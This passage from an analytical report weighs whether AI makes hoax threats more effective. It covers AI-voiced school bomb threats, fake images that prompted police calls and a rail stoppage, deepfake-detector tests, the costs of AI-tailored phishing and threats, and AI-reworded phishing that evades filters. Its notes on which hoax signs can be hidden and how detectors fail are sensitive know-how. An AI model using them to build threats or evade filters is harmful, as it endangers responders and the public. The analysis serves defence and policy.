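| 20% | 1 | 0.0001 | About 20,000 | $600 million |

In every row, responders stop the same two attacks and prevent $200 million of harm. Once about 6.7% of hoaxes have the evidence, the likelihood ratio falls to 3 and the probability that a threat with it is real falls back to the threshold, so responding is no longer worthwhile. At 20%, the ratio is 1 and responders learn nothing from the evidence.

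The harm differs before and after responders adjust. Until they adjust, they still trust the evidence, so they respond too often, up to 20 times as often as before in this example. Hoaxers benefit because a fabricated recording gets a response that a bare threat would not. The table holds the number of hoaxes fixed, but this success would probably attract more hoaxers.

Once responders stop trusting the evidence, the unnecessary responses end and hoaxers gain nothing by fabricating a recording. But responders also stop responding to the two real threats that came with genuine evidence, so they no longer prevent the $200 million of harm they used to. Counting only hoaxes or evacuations would make this look like an improvement.

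The transition could last a long time. Most call centres in the APCO survey had only a handful of swatting incidents a year, and few of those would include any given kind of evidence, so no single centre or school could estimate the likelihood ratio alone. It would need pooled records of both hoaxes and real threats, listing the evidence that came with each. British police built something similar, and it worked well. They evacuated for fewer than 1% of threats, and almost half of the threats that led to an evacuation were real. If none of the threats they dismissed was real, a real threat was about 200 times as likely as a hoax to be rated "credible".

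The harm from losing real warnings depends on how common those warnings are. For school bombings it may be small, because hardly any bombers warn the school, so the assumption that 20% of real threats include evidence has little effect. It could be much more serious for emergency calls, because people who hear a real shooting do phone the police, sometimes with gunfire in the background. Dispatchers cannot start ignoring those calls, so they will probably keep responding to nearly all of them. The harm would then still come from unnecessary responses.

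The effort of fabricating evidence also matters, and the sceptics' argument about nearly free emails doesn't account for it. If fabrication takes effort, hoaxers should stop adding evidence once responders ignore it, and the evidence would regain some of its value. In the example, the share of hoaxes with evidence might settle near 6.7%. If AI makes adding evidence effortless, hoaxers have no reason to stop.

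This result depends on the invented numbers. If a response cost less than $10,000, responding to every threat would be worthwhile at the same base rate, and believability would make no difference. At a base rate of 1 in 200, a full response to every threat would be worthwhile at a cost of up to $500,000 per threat, unless responders had some other way to tell the threats apart. Responding fully to every threat is therefore sometimes sensible.

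Officials also have a personal reason to respond below the threshold, because the public will blame them far more for ignoring a real bomb than for an unnecessary evacuation. In a 1990s report quoted in RUSI's article, the British government asked everyone to "be slow to criticise" if a decision about a threat proved wrong. Without that kind of protection from blame, many officials will evacuate for a bare threat.

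Cheap checks can make fabricated evidence less useful to a hoaxer where officials triage threats. Suppose that phoning the school and sending one officer costs $500 and reliably reveals a real attack. The check is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 1 in 200,000, so even a threat with no supporting evidence justifies it. Responders can then decide whether to evacuate based on what the officer finds, which the sender cannot fabricate from a distance. This works better for a reported gunman in a corridor than for a bomb threat, because an officer can walk past a hidden bomb without seeing it.

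## Can AI fabricate evidence that responders believe?

AI-generated voices and pictures have already closed schools, stopped trains and brought police to private homes. Several of the voices sounded obviously artificial, but officials responded anyway. Some of the pictures fooled people, who then called the police.

### Voices that sounded false and still worked

Diaz found the AI voices that swatters use on dispatchers remarkably believable. Most of the reported school cases of 2026 involved cruder voices, partly because the press can report that a voice is synthetic only if someone notices.

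The Wyoming officers searched schools in January despite their doubts, which were well founded. One told Johnson that investigators knew "right away" that the robotic voice belonged to someone outside the country. The message warned of a "negative action", apparently a shooting, if anyone told the police or looked for the bomb, but a caller abroad could hardly have carried that out himself. Colorado investigators also thought the threats of 14 January looked like a hoax, but schools there still brought in bomb-detection teams, restricted access to buildings or started late, MCAC reported.

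On 1 April 2026 a caller told Burbank High School in California that there were explosives on campus, demanded money and hung up after a brief conversation. He appeared to be disguising his voice with a device, according to the City of Burbank (2026), but school officials evacuated the building immediately.

The size of the search could affect a district's response more than the voice does. WSB-TV's *AI bomb threats shut down Georgia school district, FBI investigating* (2026) reports that the authorities believed the August threats in Jackson and Hall counties were related. Jackson County closed its whole district after threats to six schools. In Hall County, where only Cherokee Bluff High School was threatened, dogs cleared the football stadium and students went back to class, according to the Gainesville Times' *Cherokee Bluff High students back in school after AI-generated bomb threat*.

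A few days later, a series of threats in Yuba County, California, showed officials changing their response from one call to the next. CBS News' *AI-generated bomb threat at Yuba County schools disrupts classes* (2026) attributes the threats to AI. Nicole Newman, superintendent of the Wheatland Union High School District, described the response in messages to families:

- On Tuesday 18 August, police searched the campus with dog teams from a nearby air force base and several agencies. The district moved students who had already arrived to a church gym, then cancelled classes. The search found nothing.
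- On Wednesday there was a threat to the high school and to Bear River, a middle school. Newman asked families to keep their children at home, and some classes were off for a second day.
- Another anonymous call came overnight and mentioned only "schools in Wheatland". Police judged it not credible, and all schools opened on time.

Newman did not mention the caller's voice when explaining the decision to open the schools. Guards had watched the campuses overnight, staff had reviewed the camera footage, and police had swept the buildings again that morning. A more natural voice could not have changed the footage. But the last call was also vaguer than the one before it, and two days of false alarms had given everyone a reason to doubt it. A more specific threat might have closed the schools again.

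The district could dismiss the call only because it had paid for guards and searches beforehand. After a false phone threat in January, the county sheriff's office had told CBS News that it never wants to assume a threat is false. Under that policy, police spend time on a call even when nobody believes the voice.

### Pictures that fooled honest callers

In the "homeless man" prank of October 2025, people sent relatives an AI-altered picture that seemed to show a stranger inside their home. On 15 October a mother in Fountain, Colorado, reported an intruder after her adult daughter sent her such a picture. Police sent 10 officers and several detectives before learning it was a prank, according to Particle.news' *Fountain Police Mobilize After AI ‘Homeless Man’ Prank Triggers False Burglary Call*.

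Police in Round Rock, Texas, linked two home invasion reports to the prank, and police in Dorset, England, responded to another emergency call. The Round Rock police warned that such calls can end with armed officers clearing a house room by room or a SWAT team at the door, according to Particle.news' *Police Warn Viral AI Homeless Intruder Prank Is Triggering Real 911 Calls*.

These pranks are the clearest examples of fabricated evidence working, though they were not swatting in the usual sense, since the senders may have wanted only to frighten their families. The person who called the police believed what she reported, so a dispatcher listening for a liar would have heard nothing wrong. A cloned voice can have the same effect. City of Lawrence's *AI Voice Cloning Scams Hit Lawrence* (2025) describes a Kansas woman who called the police after hearing what she took to be her mother's voice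 behind a gunman's demands.

Sending her mother a picture took the daughter in Fountain almost no nerve, and she may not have thought of it as a crime. In the earlier formula, the effort e and the expected penalty pF, as the sender sees it, are therefore both close to zero. People have always been able to report an invented burglary, but without the picture she would have had to lie to the police herself.

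The penalty for the prank is uncertain. The sheriff in Brown County, Ohio, charged two juveniles over it. Police in Salem, Massachusetts, cited a state law under which anyone who deliberately sends emergency crews to an invented incident can be imprisoned for up to two and a half years. That law may not cover someone who meant to fool only a parent. Several police forces asked people to check suspicious pictures with their families before calling. That would stop most of these false reports, but a resident with a real intruder may not have time to check.

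On the night of 3 December 2025, people in Lancashire and the southern Lake District felt a magnitude 3.3 earthquake. A picture then appeared on social media that seemed to show serious damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, learned of the picture at 00:30 and immediately stopped all trains over the bridge, according to Misbar's *Trains Halted After AI-Generated Image Falsely Shows U.K. Bridge Collapse* (2025).

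Engineers found the bridge intact. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that the stoppage lasted about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight services. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) is consistent with this, reporting that the stoppage ended by about 2 a.m.

Two weeks later, nobody had established where the picture came from, although PetaPixel blames a "prankster". *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), by the law firm CMS, described the picture on 17 December as suspected AI and noted that no formal investigation had begun. Whoever made the picture may not have intended to stop any trains.

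Network Rail acted on the picture without needing to believe it. In a written answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), the rail minister, Lord Hendy, said that the company had treated it like any other unconfirmed report, "such as a call from a member of the public". Under its procedures, staff slow or stop trains and send someone to inspect, while checking drivers' reports, security cameras and sensors on the structure.

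If Hendy is right, an anonymous phone call would have stopped the same trains, which supports the sceptics. But he was defending the railway after the event, and his answer leaves out a difference between a picture and a call. Whoever made the picture only had to post it, without contacting the railway, giving a name or answering questions.

The earthquake made any report of damage more plausible, but only until somebody had looked at the bridge. A skilled photo editor could have made the picture in the few hours available. AI makes it much more likely that somebody without that skill will make such a picture before anyone has checked.

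Evidence that points to a particular person can also help investigators. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Threat made against Michigan school was generated using AI, officials say* (2025) describes a threat to a school in Kingston, Michigan, that used a student's photo. Police identified the students involved, and the school removed them. The photo may have narrowed the search, since a stranger would have had less reason to choose that student.

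### The FBI's signs of a hoax call

The FBI's April 2025 announcement on swatting, updated in August 2026, lists signs that a call may be a hoax. The list does not mention synthetic voices. The table splits up the FBI's longer entries and separates the signs that a better performance could hide from those it could not. The reasons an honest call might show each sign are illustrative and do not come from the FBI.

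| Sign | Could a better performance hide it? | Why an honest call might show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The caller mispronounces local names | Yes | Visitors do so too |
| The caller is oddly calm or seems to be reading a script | Yes | Some witnesses stay calm |
| Details are vague, or answers change | Partly | Frightened people get confused |
| Nobody else calls about the emergency | No | There may be only one witness |
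| No other report supports the story | No | The event may have just begun |
| The call comes in on a non-emergency line | No | The caller may know only that number |
| An internet number, often blocked or all zeros or nines, has contacted several targets | No | Honest people also use internet calling, though rarely to report several emergencies |
| The call comes from another country | No | A relative abroad may be calling for help |

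For now, a crude synthetic voice may reveal a hoax. The call takers who reported AI voices to the Public Safety Threat Alliance described a robotic tone and flat delivery, which resemble the FBI's description of someone reading a script. Mispronunciation and misplaced calm should become less useful clues as synthetic voices improve.

A language model might be better than a nervous teenager at avoiding vague or changing answers and keeping an invented story consistent. But the answers also have to match the facts, and a dispatcher can check some of those, for instance by calling back the number the caller gives.

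When someone reports an emergency at a busy school, the lack of other calls is strong evidence of a hoax, because hundreds of people there have phones. The number of calls isn't proof either way, because hoaxers can place more than one. In one of Purgatory's hoaxes, Evan Strauss and a partner called separately about the same Delaware school. Software could take the partner's place, but imitating a whole building of frightened witnesses would be much harder.

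When a call reports an emergency at a private home, the lack of other calls does little to show that it is a hoax. The alliance's survey found that homes are the most frequent targets. In one case from its report, someone phoned a law enforcement agency in February 2026 and claimed to have just shot his wife. If that had been true, he might well have been the only person to call. Deputies found no basis for the claim. The address belonged to an employee of an online gaming company who had been swatted before, and a department in another state received a similar call from the same number. A shared record of numbers and past targets could have given the dispatcher grounds for suspicion, however convincing the voice was.

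The FBI advises people to consider these signs together. Even together, they would not have helped much in Fountain, because they are meant for recognizing callers who lie, and the mother was frightened and believed what she reported.

### Detection software

Software might detect a synthetic voice that a dispatcher misses. NPR's *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio* describes a 2024 test of three commercial detectors on 84 clips, each five to eight seconds long. About half were real recordings of three NPR reporters, and the rest were clones of their voices speaking the same words.

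| Detector | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pindrop Security | 81 | 3 | 0 |
| AI Voice Detector, original threshold | 64 | 20 | 0 |
| AI Voice Detector, revised thresholds | 47 | 5 | 32 |
| AI or Not | About half | About half | 0 |

AI Voice Detector originally labeled a clip AI-generated if its software estimated at least a 60% probability that it was. After speaking to NPR, the company began to call anything between 20% and 80% inconclusive. This removed most of the errors but left 38% of the clips without an answer.

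AI or Not missed most of the cloned voices. After NPR told the company which product had made them, an updated version caught most of them but mistook more real voices for AI. An emergency call centre would not usually know which product a hoaxer had used.

The test was small, with only three speakers, all in English, and both voice generators and detectors have changed since 2024. The clips were probably easier to classify than emergency calls. NPR reported that poor audio and background noise can reduce accuracy, and a call from a frightened person may have both. The head of AI or Not said that phone calls leave different traces in a recording than other formats do, so a detector's score on radio clips may not apply to phone calls. NPR noted that software often detects generated voices better than people do.

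Even Pindrop's detector would raise many false alarms if a call centre used it to screen every call. Suppose that a centre receives 100,000 calls a year, that 10 are hoaxes in a synthetic voice, and that the detector misclassifies 3.6% of both real and synthetic voices, which was its overall error rate in the test. It would flag nearly all of the 10 hoaxes but also about 3,600 real callers, so only about one flag in 370 would be correct.

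Screening only the calls that report a gunman at a school would work better. Suppose that out of 200 such calls, 100 are hoaxes and 20 of those use a synthetic voice. The detector would flag about 19 of the 20 synthetic voices and six or seven human ones, so about three-quarters of its flags would be correct. But three or four of the wrongly flagged callers would be reporting a real gunman, so a dispatcher could not safely ignore flagged calls. The detector would also miss nearly all of the 80 hoaxes by human callers.

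Someone who cannot speak might use a computer voice to call for help, so responders cannot conclude that an emergency is fake just because the voice is synthetic.

General-purpose AI tools can mislead people who use them to check pictures. After a real attack on a train at Huntingdon, England, in November 2025, the chatbot Grok told users that an AI-generated picture of an injured man "appears to be a genuine photo", and Google Lens, a picture-search tool, attributed it to a BBC report without evidence (Full Fact, *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train*, 2025). A dispatcher who relied on either answer would have trusted the fake more after checking it than before. Network Rail's method avoids this problem because an engineer can inspect a bridge without deciding whether a picture of it is real.

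### Recorded gunfire and human actors

Sceptics can point out that even before generative AI, hoaxers could produce convincing evidence with acting and recordings. The Boulder caller of February 2023 had realistic gunfire in the background, and in 2022 a man with a heavy accent disrupted schools across the country by talking to operators himself.

The alliance's own report supports them on this point. It calls recorded background sounds, such as gunfire and screaming, "far more dangerous" than the AI voices its respondents described, because the sounds are meant to overwhelm a call taker's doubts. It does not compare how police responded to each, so this judgment rests on experience rather than measurement. APCO International's *Swatting Report Appendix A* groups AI-generated and pre-recorded audio together as ways to imitate distress.

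More convincing fake evidence also does little to increase the chance of a police response where dispatchers send police to nearly every report. In Contact Center Pipeline's *9-1-1 at Risk*, Jeremy DeMar of Intrado, a company that supplies emergency call systems, says the dispatchers' rule is "when in doubt, send them out".

However, police can respond to the same report in very different ways. DeMar advises dispatchers who doubt a report to send officers but share those doubts with them. The alliance similarly says that a call taker's judgment in the first seconds affects whether officers arrive with weapons drawn or approach cautiously. A hoax's believability can therefore matter even where police always respond. Someone swatting a rival's home gains much less from a cautious knock at the door than from an armed raid, and the knock is far less dangerous for the people inside.

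This weakens the sceptics' reply but does not defeat it. Tyler Barriss brought about the police shooting in Wichita without a synthetic voice, so a capable human caller can already provoke the most dangerous response. A natural-sounding synthetic voice could give the same ability to people who cannot act convincingly. The robotic voices in the school cases would not, because they give a dispatcher an obvious reason for doubt to pass on to responders.

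AI helps hoaxers more with fake pictures than with fake sounds. A caller can play the same recorded gunfire during a call about almost any building, but a fake picture of damage or an intruder has to show the right bridge or living room. Making such a picture used to take skill with editing software, but the October 2025 prank spread among people who apparently didn't need that skill.

Newer American 911 systems can also accept photographs, recorded video and live video, and DeMar warns that fabricated images and video could make false reports harder to detect. Irish police have already published examples of AI images that people sent to the authorities. If dispatchers come to rely on callers' pictures to decide how many officers to send, a fabricated picture will help a hoaxer more than it does now. Dispatchers with access to a school's own cameras could compare the picture with the school's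 footage.

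## Does AI make personalized threats cheap?

A personalized threat uses true details about its target, such as names, places, a relative's voice or a picture of the target's living room. Before AI, a generic bomb threat took almost no effort, but somebody had to research and write a personalized one separately for each target.

### The choice between reach and detail

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley contrasts scalable attacks with those that require work on each victim to explain why attackers had to choose between reaching many people and knowing much about each.

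One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If it only broke even, it also cost $2,800. For the same money, someone who spent an hour on each victim, at the US minimum wage, could reach 386 people.

Targeting raises the success rate. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email (one meant to trick the recipient into clicking a link or giving up a password) and 72% fell for a targeted one. But this 4.5-fold increase cannot make up for reaching about 900,000 times fewer people. Adding personal details to the spam campaign would have increased profit only if they cost less than two or three thousandths of a cent per email.

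A targeted attacker therefore had to find victims worth far more than average. Everyone else escaped because they were not worth an hour of an attacker's time. In mass attacks, by contrast, "you attack everyone as often as possible", Herley said in a talk reported in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010).

Automated research and writing ease this choice but do not remove it. In the largest experiment so far, a tailored email cost about three cents. At that price, $2,800 would pay for about 93,000 emails, or 240 times the 386 in Herley's example. The spammer still reached 3,750 times more people than those 93,000, and three cents is at least a thousand times what he could have afforded to add to each email. Tailored threats to 200 people at one company, though, would cost $6 in total.

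Herley's limit also applies only to people who want money. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* argues that targeted attacks are of little use to a thief who cannot cheaply work out which strangers are worth robbing. A hoaxer with a grudge already knows whom he wants to frighten, and he often knows personal details too, as a pupil knows his head teacher's name. Automated research helps most when the sender and the target are strangers, or when there are many targets.

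### Experiments with targeted phishing

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. The researchers then divided them at random into four groups and sent each group a different kind of phishing email:

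- An ordinary scam email got clicks from 12%.
- An email that human experts wrote for students and researchers in general got clicks from 54%.
- Emails that an AI system tailored to each person, after looking them up on the web, also got clicks from 54%.
- Emails from the same system, with a person correcting its mistakes, got clicks from 56%.

The system found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets and profiled the wrong person in 4% of cases. Each email cost about four cents. The researchers also did the same work by hand for four people, which took about 34 minutes per person.

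The AI-tailored emails did as well as the experts' email, but everyone in the expert group received the same message, well aimed at the group as a whole. Matching that message is a lower standard than matching a human who researches each target. Individual details did not appear to add any clicks, but with only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, reports the same click rates for the same number of participants, so it is not a second test.

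AI had improved relative to people since the year before. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), emails written by the language model GPT-4 got clicks from 30–44% of recipients, while emails that people designed using a set of persuasion rules got clicks from 69–79%.

A much larger experiment was less favourable to AI. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. The staff knew a test was coming but not exactly when. Given only an email address, the AI system searched for public information about its owner and used it to write a tailored message. For comparison, a senior researcher tailored 100 emails by hand, with five minutes to research and two minutes to write each one.

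| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks on generic emails | 12% | About 4% |
| Clicks on one expert email for the whole group | 54% | No such group |
| Clicks on emails tailored by hand | No such group | 24.2% |
| Clicks on emails tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Cost of AI tailoring, per email | 4 cents | 3 cents |
| Time to tailor one by hand | 34 minutes | 7 minutes |

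Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI tailoring almost tripled the click rate, but part of that gap comes from who received which email. The researchers found public information about only half of the staff and sent most of the generic emails to the other half, who tended to click less. Among staff with public information, an average of about 6% clicked on generic emails. On that fairer comparison, tailoring raised clicks by roughly three-quarters.

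People with the longest profiles clicked on about 6% of the tailored emails, compared with more than 12% for everyone else, so more information did not make the emails more effective. The researchers think that when the AI had a lot of material, it paraphrased it and lost the concrete details that made the shorter messages convincing.

The human's emails worked more than twice as well as the AI's, but each took about 85 cents of labour at the minimum wage. That comes to $3.50 per click, compared with about 30 cents for the AI. The difference in quality has probably narrowed, since the researchers used small models on their own hardware, and ChatGPT wrote better profiles in a small trial. The AI's cost can also be lower. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating an email based on someone's social media posts at 0.2 to 0.4 cents.

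### Why a click is different from an alarm

A person can click a link in a second without consulting anyone, but an evacuation requires a decision from an official, who can first phone the police, talk to colleagues and look outside.

Targeted phishing also works by seeming ordinary, while a threat has to cause alarm, which invites the scrutiny that phishers try to avoid. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, about 40% of the people who explained their reaction to an AI-tailored email said the personal details made them trust it. In the German experiment's follow-up survey, people who had clicked on an AI-tailored email reported little pressure to click, though the survey drew only 19 complete responses across all types of email.

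Personal details could still matter more in a threat than in a phishing email, because they suggest that the sender is nearby or has been watching. CISA's guidance treats references to particular pupils as a reason for concern, so naming a real pupil might lead a school to run a full search instead of a quiet check. The size of this effect would be hard to measure, since researchers cannot send realistic threats to schools to see which ones cause an evacuation.

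Mistakes weaken a threat more than they weaken a phishing campaign. If a phisher's software profiles the wrong person 4% of the time, he loses about 4% of his clicks, but a threat that names a teacher who left years ago gives the school a reason to dismiss it.

AI companies should also find threats easier to block than phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues point out that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intention, so a model cannot reliably distinguish the two. A message that says a child will be shot is recognizable as a threat from its words. In practice, though, the safeguards let some threats through. Alice Marwick of the research organization Data & Society called most of them "more like a lazy traffic cop than a firm barrier" in The Star's *AI is making death threats way more realistic* (2025), reprinted from the New York Times.

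### Threats that used a real face or voice

In 2025 Caitlin Roper, who works for the Australian activist group Collective Shout, received AI-generated pictures and videos of her own violent death. In some of the videos she wore a blue floral dress that she owns and had worn in a newspaper photo a few years earlier. Roper told the New York Times that such details made the threats feel more real. Until recently, imitating an ordinary person's face or voice took many photos or hours of recordings. By the time of the article, one profile picture or less than a minute of speech was enough. Some of the harassers claimed that they had also used the chatbot Grok to research where to find the women they targeted.

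A threat can terrify its target without prompting a quick police response. In September 2023 a man posted a video in which an animated figure murders Jennifer Johnson, a Florida judge, whom it named while describing her divorce, children, home and workplace. Johnson reported it immediately, but said that law enforcement took five months to treat it seriously, according to The 19th's *‘Not a way to live’* (2025). A court eventually sentenced the man to 15 years in prison. The 19th presents the video as AI, but The Star says he most likely made it with a tool in the video game Grand Theft Auto 5. Either way, a threat full of correct personal details got a far slower response than schools and police usually give to an anonymous bomb threat.

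The woman in Lawrence, Kansas, who reported a gunman after hearing what seemed to be her mother's voice had also seen her mother's number on the screen. According to the City of Lawrence, her brother had received the same call, and their mother was not answering her phone. Officers used a location-sharing app to trace the phone to the mother's workplace and were about to surround the building when the phone began to move. They found it in a car with a man and a woman inside and made a "high-risk" stop, in which officers draw their weapons, order people out and handcuff them. The woman in the car was only giving a man she knew a lift to collect his car.

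The city's October 2025 newsletter dates the call to the previous month. It is uncertain whether AI produced the voice. The city says it did but describes no analysis of a recording, and a daughter who sees her mother's number on the screen might mistake another woman's cry for her mother's. A Kansas City police spokesman said victims rarely know whether such a voice is real, according to Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police*.

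A resident of Boone County, Missouri, received a similar call on 17 July 2026, with a daughter's name and number on the screen and an apparent imitation of her voice. Police found the daughter safe in another city, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1615*. Both callers wanted a ransom, so for them the police response was a failure. But the cases show that a cloned voice, or a good enough imitation, can bring a large armed response to a private person whom a generic bomb threat would not mention.

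AI has also been used to tailor threats for profit. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a hacker who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and extort its owners. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the campaign hit at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services, with demands of $75,000 to $500,000. The hacker used Claude to set the demands based on the stolen financial records and to write "visually alarming" ransom notes, according to a passage quoted in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025).

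The hacker really had the data, so these threats were not hoaxes. But AI researched and wrote a series of tailored threats, much as Carlini and colleagues had predicted three months earlier. The demands were large enough to justify spending days on each victim by hand, so these were the valuable targets that Herley expected people to attack anyway. The campaign is stronger evidence that AI lets one person handle more victims than it is that AI makes low-value victims worth attacking.

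### Personal details before AI

Sceptics can reply that senders already had personal details. The Public Safety Threat Alliance reports that swatters routinely collect relatives' names, workplaces and descriptions of homes from leaked data, social media and commercial data brokers, then use them in the call to make it seem that the caller is at the scene. By 2024, senders of sextortion emails, which demand money to keep supposed sexual footage private, were including street-level photographs of the recipient's home. Ordinary software can put a name, an address and a picture into a template, so this kind of personalization was already cheap to do in bulk.

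Research is also a small part of the price of a swatting. At the minimum wage, 34 minutes of work costs about $4, while the alliance's average price is $50 to $75, so even free research would not lower the price by much.

AI helps hoaxers more when the useful detail, such as a dress in an old newspaper photo, is not in a database. The people behind the AI-voiced school calls of 2026 made little use of such details, and in Vermont they played the same script to every school they called. They probably had no reason to personalize the calls, since the generic message was already closing schools.

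### The cost of 1,000 tailored threats

Suppose someone wants to send 1,000 threats, each tailored to a different target, and values their time at the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Suppose also that each threat takes as much work as a phishing email did in the two experiments, and that AI costs four cents per message.

| Method | Time per threat | Total time | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
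| By hand, thorough | 34 minutes | 567 hours | $4,110 |
| By hand, hurried | 7 minutes | 117 hours | $850 |
| AI, with a person checking each one | 1 minute | 17 hours | $160 |
| AI alone | None | None | $40 |

AI therefore cuts the cost by 95% or more if nobody checks the results. The table leaves out the work of building the system, which took Heiding and colleagues about 260 hours. The system would make up that time after about 460 threats compared with thorough work by hand, or about 2,200 compared with hurried work. That estimate is from 2024, and building the system would probably take much less time today because AI agents can now do much of the programming.

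Whether saving up to $4,000 changes anyone's decision depends on how police investigate. In the earlier example, each threat carried a 1% chance of a punishment worth $50,000. If police treat the 1,000 threats as separate cases, they will almost certainly solve at least one, so the sender's expected penalty is close to $50,000. AI then lowers his total expected cost from about $54,000 to $50,000, which would tempt few people who weren't already willing to send the threats.

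If police treat the whole series as one case and still have only a 1% chance of solving it, the expected penalty is $500. AI lowers the total cost from about $4,600 to $540, or from $1,350 to $540 if he would otherwise have rushed the work by hand. Labour was the main obstacle in that situation, so the sceptics' argument fails. Reality is probably between the two situations, because a large series attracts more investigators and gives them more clues.

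AI saves a hoaxer at most about $4 of work on a single target, while the expected penalty is $500. The savings are large for someone who wants to frighten hundreds of strangers individually, but few known hoaxers have wanted to do that. Most either had a grudge against particular people or wanted to empty as many buildings as possible, for which one generic message was enough. The people who harassed Collective Shout sent large numbers of threatening posts, but they aimed them at a few women.

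## Can filters still recognize hoaxes when AI varies the wording?

When a hoaxer sends the same message to every target, recipients can easily recognize the hoax by comparing copies. A language model can word each copy differently at almost no cost, so matching identical text should catch fewer hoaxes. But AI does much less to disguise how and when the messages arrive.

### How responders recognize a mass hoax

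Pattern-based filtering sorts messages or calls by features they share with known hoaxes. The simplest feature is the text. One email reached nine schools in Northern Ireland in 2025, and seven Vermont schools heard the same script in 2026. Responders can also recognize a sender or phone number. Most of the false reports of school attackers in autumn 2022 came from fewer than a dozen numbers. Timing helps too, since a real attacker is very unlikely to threaten 20 schools on one morning. But each school sees only its own copy, so somebody has to share reports before anyone can notice a match.

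Someone who sees enough messages from a wave of hoaxes can still recognize the wave when the wording varies. The bitcoin bomb threats of December 2018 differed in wording but demanded the same sum on the same day.

When a threat matches others, responders can block it before anyone reads it, or read it and reduce their response. For example, a school that learns 40 others have received the same threat might send an officer instead of evacuating. CISA's guidance for schools recommends only a reduced response, treating identical threats to many schools as a reason for less concern.

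### Content and delivery

| Signal | Type | Effect of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording of an email or script of a call | Content | Easy to vary |
| Voice | Content | Easy to vary |
| The claim itself, such as a bomb in a school | Content | Details can vary, but it must still be a threat |
| Sending servers and accounts | Delivery | Little |
| Route of a call through phone companies | Delivery | Little |
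| Volume and timing | Delivery | Little |

AI does have some effect on delivery. Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026) note in *Robocalls* that AI programming assistants let people without technical skill use cloud calling services. But their calls still pass through accounts and networks that keep records.

The same study is good evidence that delivery signals work without any content. The researchers analysed 8.7 million calls made between June 2025 and February 2026 to their "honeypot" of more than 100,000 phone numbers that nobody used. Callers can display a false number, so the researchers linked two displayed numbers if both had called the same honeypot number within 24 hours, rather than trusting the number itself to identify the caller. In the American data, these links alone sorted about 202,000 displayed numbers into separate groups, and further statistical clustering changed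 almost nothing.

They then compared the groups with what the callers had said. Messages from the same group had an average similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.52 for messages from different groups, where 1 means identical meaning. Only 1,459 of the American numbers had usable transcripts, but the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

The method would not transfer directly to hoaxes because it needs two callers to reach the same number, and a hoaxer usually calls each school once. An analyst would have to link seven calls to seven schools by the type of target and the hour, which is weaker evidence.

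Language models can also group messages by meaning when the wording differs. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 3.8 million phishing emails reported over 13 months. Removing duplicates and incomplete messages left 2.9 million different emails, so exact matching would have sorted them poorly. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to label each email by its theme, the action it requested and whom it impersonated. On 1,000 emails that two researchers had labelled by hand, the model scored at least 0.98 out of 1. No theme covered more than 21.3% of the emails, but 73% asked the reader to follow a link.

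However, a match in meaning is weaker evidence of a shared sender than a match in wording. If two schools receive the same unusual paragraph, it almost certainly came from one sender, but differently worded bomb threats may have come from different senders, because most bomb threats have similar content. So AI can reduce what responders learn from comparing threats, even if every threat remains easy to recognize as a threat.

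### Tests on AI-written spam and phishing

The available tests of filters use spam and phishing rather than hoax threats. The newest is in *SoK*, a review by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025, updated August 2026). They ran ten phishing detectors, five from universities and five from industry, on public collections of human-written and AI-written messages. Nine did worse on the AI-written messages. The table gives five of the results as Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

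| Detector | Human-written | AI-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SecureNet | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| ScamLLM | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Rspamd | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Email Agent | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The two sets of messages came from different collections, so AI authorship may not explain the whole drop. At least half of the detectors already scored below 0.25 on human-written messages, so their accuracy could not fall much.

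In a more controlled test, the same 1,600 phishing messages were rewritten in three ways. Detection rates differed significantly between the three versions, so wording alone can matter a good deal. Detection also depended on which language model wrote the emails. SecureNet, the best university detector, caught only 7.4% of the phishing emails from one model, while another detector caught 87.8% of them. A filter that does well against one model may therefore fail against the next, though detectors with such different weaknesses might work better together.

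Some evidence supports combining signals in calls as well. *RoboKA* (2026) tested robocall detectors against altered scripts, emotional speech and cloned voices. Detectors that used one kind of signal were brittle, and a system that combined several generalized better.

Earlier results support the same conclusion, but the figures are second-hand. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites one experiment in which spam detection accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT, and another in which phishing emails from three chatbots evaded detection in over 70% of cases. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites a substantial drop in the performance of widely used filters, including Gmail's, on messages that a language model had rephrased.

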